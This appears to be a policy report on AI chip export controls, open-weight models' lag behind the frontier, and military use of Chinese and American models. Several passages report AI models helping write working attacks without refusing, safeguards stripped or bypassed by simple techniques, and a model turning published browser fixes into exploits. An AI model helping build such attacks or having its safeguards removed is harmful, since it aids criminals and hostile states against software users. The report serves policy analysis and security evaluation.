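Most uses don't require the largest open model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single server of eight H200s. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model at this precision on rented Nvidia chips. CAISI judged its hacking ability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in ten longer tests it never refused to help write working attacks. Users can also remove the refusals, as they can with any open-weight model.

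A criminal group could therefore get this ability by renting one server, which it could do in almost any country.

Other models need even less. Quilici and colleagues got their best results with MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, on two B300s. They also rated the 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 far above Nvidia's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. At half a byte per weight, that version takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

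Many military uses also need little compute. Even a large intelligence office, with a thousand analysts, could run K3 on two to seven servers, which an army could smuggle in or take from a civilian data centre. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage would be much smaller than K3 and could run on the drone. The number of chips matters more if an army wants many thousands of AI agents searching for weaknesses in foreign networks day and night.

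### Chinese models in foreign data centres

A user can also avoid buying chips by paying a company that already has them to run the model. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips for customers around the world. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, sell access to DeepSeek's latest model.

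A company can sometimes host an open-weight model without the developer's help. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the operator Umans, describes how Umans began serving K3 without a partnership with Moonshot, using sixteen B300s in one of its setups. Under K3's licence, though, a company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to the model has to negotiate terms with Moonshot. Moonshot can therefore earn money from American chips that it could not legally buy.

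China's chip shortage hardly stops foreign customers from using Chinese models. Bresnick argues that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export, but a bank in Brazil can use K3 through an American data centre. The rule Washington issued in November 2026 targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and doesn't prevent this. Bresnick thinks the arrangement undermines the American aim of leading in models as well as chips.

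Using a hosted model gives a rival state much less than running its own copy. The hosting company can see who its customers are and close their accounts, so they depend on it much as a closed model's customers depend on the developer. Customers could still hide behind false accounts, as Anthropic says the distillers did. An army would also be reluctant to send secret documents to an American data centre.

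### What the controls still ration

After a strong model is released, chip controls mainly limit how much a country can use it. They have almost no effect on a criminal group, a small company or an intelligence office, because each needs only a few servers. But they seriously constrain a country that wants to run millions of agents writing software, or to give its whole population a free assistant that runs on its best model.

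The limit on agents will probably matter more over time. Quilici and colleagues report that long sessions with agents now make up most of the work of running models commercially. An agent can use hundreds of times as much computing power as a person asking occasional questions, so the same chips serve far fewer agents than people. Chips used to run a model are also unavailable for training the next version.

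Governments can decide who gets scarce chips, though. If Beijing gave the People's Liberation Army first claim on China's chips, the army could run thousands of copies of K3 while consumers and ordinary companies made do with smaller models. A thousand copies, at eight B300s each, would take 8,000 chips, or 5–13% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The controls would then hold back China's economy more than its most important military projects, unless those projects also needed hundreds of thousands of agents.

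Better software also weakens the limit. In vLLM's tests on sixteen chips, having a small model draft several tokens for K3 to check raised single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain is smaller when many users share the chips, but engineers publish improvements like this almost every month, and Chinese laboratories can use them too. Keeping the same limit on use would require tighter supply each year, unless demand for agents grew faster than the software improved.

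## How far open models trail the frontier, and whether the lag matters

Downloading an open-weight model gets around a control only if the model is good enough to matter, and the most capable models are still closed. Supporters of controls can therefore argue that controls still protect the newest abilities, because people who rely on downloads get only what the leaders had some months earlier. This lag is the time between when a frontier model first reaches a capability level and when an open-weight model first matches it. The strength of the argument depends on how long the lag is and what governments and companies can do with the time.

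### The measurements

CAISI tests models itself in several fields. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same for hacking ability, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was its first public comparison of open and closed models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also has a separate hacking index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and it lists its findings by date in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

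| Published | Source | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, average since January 2023 | Best on each day | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General, nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
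| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Best tested | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

All of these estimates put the lag between two and eight months, but they differ on whether it is shrinking. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four.

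### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The method uses the full record of successes and failures to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty, so it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same tasks.

On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model with capability *c* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

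chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*d* − *c*) ÷ 400))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Each additional 400 points of capability multiplies its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

Suppose model A solves 76% of a set of easy tasks and 24% of a set of hard ones. Its odds are about 3.2 to 1 on the easy set and 1 to 3.2 on the hard set, a tenfold difference, so the hard tasks are 400 points more difficult. Model B attempts only the hard tasks and solves half. Its odds there are 3.2 times A's, which puts it 200 points above A. The method then predicts that B would solve about 91% of the easy tasks, even though it wasn't tested on them. CAISI does this for 35 models at once, finding the values that best fit all the results.

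In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. At those scores, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 93%, on a task that V4 solves half the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4.

CAISI converts a gap in points into months by finding the American model that had reached the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

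The formula assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty and that one number can describe a model's ability, but real models are better at some fields than others. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but solved only 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The total therefore depends on how much each field counts. CAISI weights its five fields equally, while someone worried mainly about hacking would give it more weight. CAISI later fitted a separate scale for hacking, which is why GLM-5.2 has two lags in the table.

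### Why the figures differ

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models roughly two months old. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them weren't public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

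Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to. Epoch AI thinks open developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones, so its four-month estimate of the lag is probably too short. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks in a way that made it brittle on other tasks. Clark's company competes with Moonshot, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, which look more successful if the lag is long. But AISI and Epoch have no such role, and their figures overlap with CAISI's.

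The lag also depends on the kind of task. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test (89.3% to 89.8%) but scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking challenges. AISI found that the lag varied within hacking too, though by less. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

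The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better one. Epoch's averages include this waiting time, and its figure for GLM-5.3 seems to include some too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, counting back from October. Z.ai had published the weights in August, so the lag at release was probably nearer five months.

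Part of the disagreement is statistical. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, its estimate of the average lag would be six months.

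In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) object to using one set of benchmarks over several years, because developers improve on a popular benchmark until every good model does well on it and the gap seems to close. They instead used different tests for each of three recent eras, which were early scaling, reasoning models and agents. In each era, a closed laboratory jumped ahead and others worked out how to copy it. Open models took half as long to match the first closed model of each new era as they had in the era before. Raschka used one index throughout and found no such trend in the lags at release, which were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

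### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3's general score put it 95 days behind the frontier, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It was further behind in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers gave it ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 earned 32% of the available marks and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none.

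K3 did better in the simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-guarded systems. K3's overall hacking score is also uncertain, because the testers estimated it from ExploitBench alone.

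In April, before these tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would match those jumps. Z.ai came close in August with GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, the company reported 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw into an attack, it reported 54.4%, against 78% for Mythos 5.

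The ExploitBench score is close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai ran its own test and the conditions may have differed. In September, CAISI independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

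### Models that the public can't use

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and Epoch leaves out models without enough public test results. Both point out that laboratories may have had stronger models in private, so the true gap may be larger. CAISI's tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, give some idea of how much larger. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, the best public model in CAISI's comparison, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

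Laboratories use models privately before releasing them, which adds a hidden period to the lag. If a laboratory holds a model for three months, an open model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the laboratory. Outsiders rarely know how long that period is. Open developers hold models back too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Alibaba sells some of its Qwen models only as a service, so the lag of open weights isn't the same as the lag between China and the United States.

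Hidden models matter to a state worried about a rival's army. But the published lag may understate how useful open models are to criminals, because CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards off, and ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. An open model that helps with every request may be more useful to a hacker than a better closed model that refuses. It may also be cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

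### What a delay buys

Suppose open models match each new ability six months after closed ones, and a frontier rule makes closed developers prevent misuse. Criminals can't easily get the new ability for six months, but after that they can download it. The value of this delay depends on how quickly defenders can prepare.

If defenders need *D* months to prepare and the lag is *L* months, people are exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if the lag is longer. With a six-month lag, software companies that need four months to repair the flaws a new model can find would be ready in time. A government that needs two years to improve its defences against a new biological threat would leave people exposed for eighteen months, so the rule would have removed only a quarter of the danger period. If Amodei is right that biological defence takes years, the lag gives little protection in the field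 that worries him most. The calculation assumes that defenders learn of the danger at once and use all the time they have.

Mythos Preview is the best real example of the lag mattering. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's limited release of the model let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. The defenders' head start lasted between four and five months. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile, but the number of vulnerabilities found suggests that the time was useful.

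Finding a security flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to its 200 million users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A better closed model doesn't help users during that gap, because the attacker learns from the fix itself. Defenders who get early access to strong models need to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

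How much the lag matters also depends on the danger. With biological weapons, the lag gives protection only until an open model can help someone make one. After that, improvements in closed models don't reduce the danger unless they also help defenders. Military competition depends more on the difference between the two sides, so a rival that is always six months behind may be at a lasting disadvantage. The lag is therefore a stronger argument for chip controls aimed at a rival army than for safety rules aimed at particular dangerous abilities.

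Clark reaches a similar conclusion about safety rules, arguing that most AI policy assumes governments can intervene through a small number of companies, and that this assumption fails once a model like Kimi K3 is published. He also expects publishing such models to bring large benefits, including more new businesses. A government can use the lag to estimate how long it can rely on those companies before it needs protections that work without them, such as better software security.

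A new restriction helps only by the time it adds to the existing lag. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which matched what closed models could do 177 days earlier. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind. If Washington had barred Amazon from publishing Ergo, anyone willing to use a Chinese model would have lost nothing in general ability. Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 added roughly a tenth to the defenders' head start. The work Z.ai did during the delay seems to have helped less. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

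### Six months at a faster pace

When models improve faster, a lag of the same length means a larger gap in capability. On its index, Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.1 points a month. By 11 November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a gain of about 2.2 points a month since April. A six-month lag was therefore worth about 7 points at the earlier pace and is worth about 13 at the later one, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. These figures are rough because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive, and a point may not mean the same thing at every level.

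The capability gap between open and closed models is the time lag multiplied by the speed of progress. If the speed doubles and the lag halves, as Cloutier and colleagues found it did from one era to the next, the gap stays the same.

Faster progress makes a lag of the same length more valuable to the country in front. If AI also speeds up AI research, as Amodei expects, a six-month lead could become hard to close. Defenders gain less because testing a fix, installing it in a hospital or vaccinating people still takes about as long, and more new AI abilities arrive in the meantime. Better models can shorten some of this work, as they did when defenders used Mythos Preview to search for flaws, but not all of it.

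### Whether chips set the lag

If the lag came mainly from a shortage of chips, tighter export controls would lengthen it. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

This suggests that the compute needed to reach GPT-5's level halved about every three months, whether through better methods, distillation or other savings. If that pace continued and catching up depended only on compute, halving a laboratory's compute would delay it by about three months. Rhodium Group expected strict enforcement to double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, which on the same assumptions would add about three months to the lag.

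The estimate could easily be wrong, since it rests on one pair of models and Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. It also doesn't account for Heim's point that a country can concentrate its chips on one model. If the savings slowed, the same shortage of chips would cause a longer delay. But the wider record suggests that a large advantage in chips produces a fairly small lead in time. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet Chinese open models have stayed within months of the frontier.

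Amazon's Ergo is evidence that access to chips doesn't fully explain the lag. The export controls don't restrict Amazon's purchases, yet its open model trailed Moonshot's by about three months. The lag also depends on which companies try to build strong open models and what they choose to publish. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero even if China got no more chips.

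## What a rival state gains from a released model

If an American laboratory published its best model tomorrow, China, Russia and North Korea could all download the same file, but they wouldn't all gain the same amount. A state's gain is the difference between the released model and the best model it could otherwise use. That alternative might be a model trained at home, a paid service run by a foreign company, or weights that a developer in a third country has published. For any one task,

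gain = R − the largest of H, S and T

where R is how well the released model does the task, and H, S and T are the same measure for the home-trained model, the service and the third-country download. If the result is negative, the state keeps what it has and gains nothing.

Suppose an army wants to sort captured documents. Its own model labels 60% of them correctly, a model from a third country 70%, and a foreign company's paid service 80%. A newly released model that labels 75% correctly doesn't help with documents the army is willing to send to the foreign company, because the paid service is more accurate. But the army won't send secret documents abroad, so for those its best alternative is the third-country model, which it can run itself, and the released model improves accuracy by five percentage points.

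NTIA's marginal risk is similar to the gain defined here, but it covers everyone who might misuse a model, not just one state. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* explains that the gain varies because China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller actors may rely more on open ones.

### China when American open models led

China's gain from American releases was probably largest in 2023, when few models made elsewhere were as good as the best American open ones. Anthropic didn't sell its models in China, and the companies behind Qwen, GLM and Baichuan had only begun to publish theirs.

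The best-known military use of an American open model is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering officers' questions. Six researchers from three institutions described it in a paper published in June 2024. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that the researchers had fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models, with 13 billion weights, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

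Accounts differ on which model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Cheung (2024) identifies it as Llama-13B in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. If that means the original, ChatBIT was built on weights that Meta had offered only to approved researchers and that others had copied and posted, which a ban on open publication wouldn't have prevented.

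ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B on two standard measures that score answers by how many words and phrases they share with a reference answer. Vicuna is another fine-tuned LLaMA of the same size, which reportedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. A model trained on military text would be expected to do better on military questions than a general model of equal size, so the result shows that the fine-tuning worked but is little evidence of ChatBIT's value to an intelligence officer. The researchers didn't specify whether the army had put it into service. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that they warned in the same paper that current language models invent too much to be used directly for intelligence from public sources.

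Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She was right that ChatBIT was a small project, but it could be small because Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

Cheung describes other projects that used Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a smaller program made adjustments from moment to moment. In the researchers' own simulation, this raised the jamming score by 25–31%. Researchers at Norinco, a state arms company, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, studied using it to summarise reports and decide which incidents needed a response first. All of these projects were studies or simulations.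 Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them.

### China when its own models lead

By December 2026, an ordinary American open release offered China very little, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier than any American open model. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world. To give China a substantial gain, an American company would have to publish a model near the best closed ones. Even then, China would gain about three months of progress in general ability, though the gain in hacking would probably be larger.

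Tenders issued by the Chinese army (the PLA) reflect the change. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (*China's next-generation weapons*). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents collected at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In November 2026 two House committees published further examples, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The table combines the two sets. Zhipu is another name for Z.ai.

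| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to run and adapt on an office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A practice range for hacking, with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
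| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and agent development on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The request for H100s suggests that American weights were still in some use. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek fine-tuned, since DeepSeek's own R1 is nearly ten times as large. The laboratory could have managed without the Llama-based model, because DeepSeek had made similar models from Qwen's weights.

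These procurement notices record what units wanted to buy, which may differ from what they received. The House committees didn't identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and called adoption "nascent".

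Suppliers and universities have made bolder claims. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek had released R1 only a month earlier, leaving little time to integrate and test it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the speed doesn't show whether the assessments were any good. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help groups of drones decide how to deal with small, low-flying targets.

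The best-supported accounts of daily use involve office and research work. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek. Police use DeepSeek mostly to draft documents. Haver thinks the PLA is likely using it for intelligence too, but she relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and she warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

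Some PLA specialists are doubtful. Cheung and Lau report that experts at an army artillery academy judged R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles, and that V3 sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau describe V3 as the more compact model, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so the comparison may involve reduced versions of the models.

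Most of this use probably didn't depend on publication, since the PLA may be able to get models directly from Chinese developers. The State Department said in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu had a line of contact with the unit. Publication does make the work easier for contractors, who can put a model on an isolated military network without negotiating with its developer. Private companies have won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau.

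McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models. If they are right, the secret model that Amodei fears didn't yet exist in early 2026, and published Chinese models were a fair guide to the best domestic models available to the PLA.

### Lessons and savings

A state can also learn from a released model how to train its own. In 2024 NTIA cited evidence that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Llama models to train models of similar ability. The weights show a model's architecture, but much of the information on how to train it comes from the developer's technical paper. If Meta had kept Llama's weights private and published the same papers, Chinese engineers would still have learned a great deal.

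Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Z.ai and other laboratories had adopted a method DeepSeek devised to reduce the computing and memory a model needs. Chan (2026) presented this work as a response to the chip shortage. USCC credits China's open approach with helping its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite that shortage. American engineers can read the same papers, so the sharing helps Chinese laboratories more in absolute terms than relative to their American rivals.

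A Chinese laboratory that used Llama 3.1 405B instead of training an equivalent model would save about $62 million on the final training run, at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed. Chan reported that Alibaba alone plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, so the saving would be little more than a thousandth of one company's budget. The time and chips saved would be worth more to the laboratory than the money.

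A released model frees money for a government only if that government would otherwise have paid to train its own. A government that never planned to train a large model may still gain an ability it wouldn't have had without the release.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia is the best-documented example. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), Russian developers adapt Western models such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, for the army and the rest of the government, rather than trying to compete at the frontier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* adds that Russian forces label battlefield data and use it to refine their software.

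Russia gains a lot from open models overall but may gain little from any single release. If Meta had never published Llama, Russian developers could have used Mistral, Qwen or DeepSeek. If Washington stopped all American releases now, they would still have the Chinese models, which are better, so Russia depends more on Beijing's decisions than on Washington's.

China may stop publishing its best models, given the reported talks on limiting foreign access to them. If it did, and didn't supply Russia privately, a strong American release would become much more valuable to Russia, because the best alternative would be a downloaded model that was going out of date. American restrictions would then matter more than they do today.

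The same reasoning applies to Iran and North Korea, which face American arms embargoes and have little prospect of training a frontier model. Foreign companies can also close their accounts. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off state-linked hackers, including groups from both countries. Such groups could keep using a model whose weights they had downloaded, because no supplier could cut off their access.

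These states probably have most to gain in hacking, since a small group needs only a few servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China estimated that anyone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also described breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells them as a service, so the breaches show what such a model can do but not how much publication contributed.

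### Data, organisation and closed services

Sceptics reply that using a model well takes much more than having it. Chinese military researchers complained that Llama's training data was too general and contained too little Chinese, so they had to collect their own. Russia has years of recent battlefield data, while China last fought a major war in 1979. The same model could therefore be more useful to Russia for some military tasks, even though China has far more engineers.

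A state's organisation and hardware can also limit what it gains from a released model. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Georgetown researchers found the breadth and pace of the PLA's experiments remarkable, but also refers to a "distrustful general staff". Purges have removed more than 100 senior Chinese officers, many in connection with corruption in buying equipment. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes Chinese local governments that lack the computers and electricity to adopt DeepSeek quickly.

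These obstacles reduce the value of every model, including those a state trains itself. An army that can use only a fifth of a model's extra ability still gains that fifth. The obstacles may also shrink. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers cared more about spreading AI through industry and government than about building the most powerful system, and experience from that effort could also help an army use AI.

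Sceptics also reply that hostile states use American models even when the weights are kept private. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers linked to the PLA widely used distillation. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American intelligence and security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

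Closed services didn't meet all of the Chinese army's needs. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. A downloaded model of similar quality would have spared them most of that work. OpenAI could have stopped them by closing their account, but only before they had collected enough summaries.

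## What Chinese models trained under chip restrictions show

Chinese laboratories have trained their models under American chip controls since October 2022. They publish many of the results, so outsiders can judge the controls' effects. If the controls worked as intended, the models should be worse, or arrive later, than they would have with unlimited chips. Nobody can observe that alternative, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same models, beginning with two from DeepSeek.

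### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day, largely because investors feared that good AI no longer needed so many expensive chips. They were alarmed by the $5.576 million cost of V3's training run, given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a little under two months, and the cost assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

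Because the H800's links are slow, chips in a large cluster can spend a lot of time waiting for one another. DeepSeek's engineers kept each chip calculating while data moved in the background, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. They also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit instead of sixteen-bit numbers, which halves the data to store and move. V3's design also helped, because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

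The total compute used to train V3 was still about as expected for a model of its design. Standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict that training it would take 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours.

The $5.6 million covers one successful run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the later work on R1. In January 2025 Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and put their cost at around $1 billion. The V3 run used about 4% of that number for two months. Renting all 50,000 for a year at $2 an hour would cost $876 million, more than 150 times the price of the run. Even if DeepSeek had only half that many chips, the cost of one run would be a poor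 guide to the cost of running a competitive laboratory.

### The 2025 debate

Critics thought DeepSeek had shown that the controls were useless or counterproductive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with limited computing power had found ways to use it more efficiently. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to develop faster.

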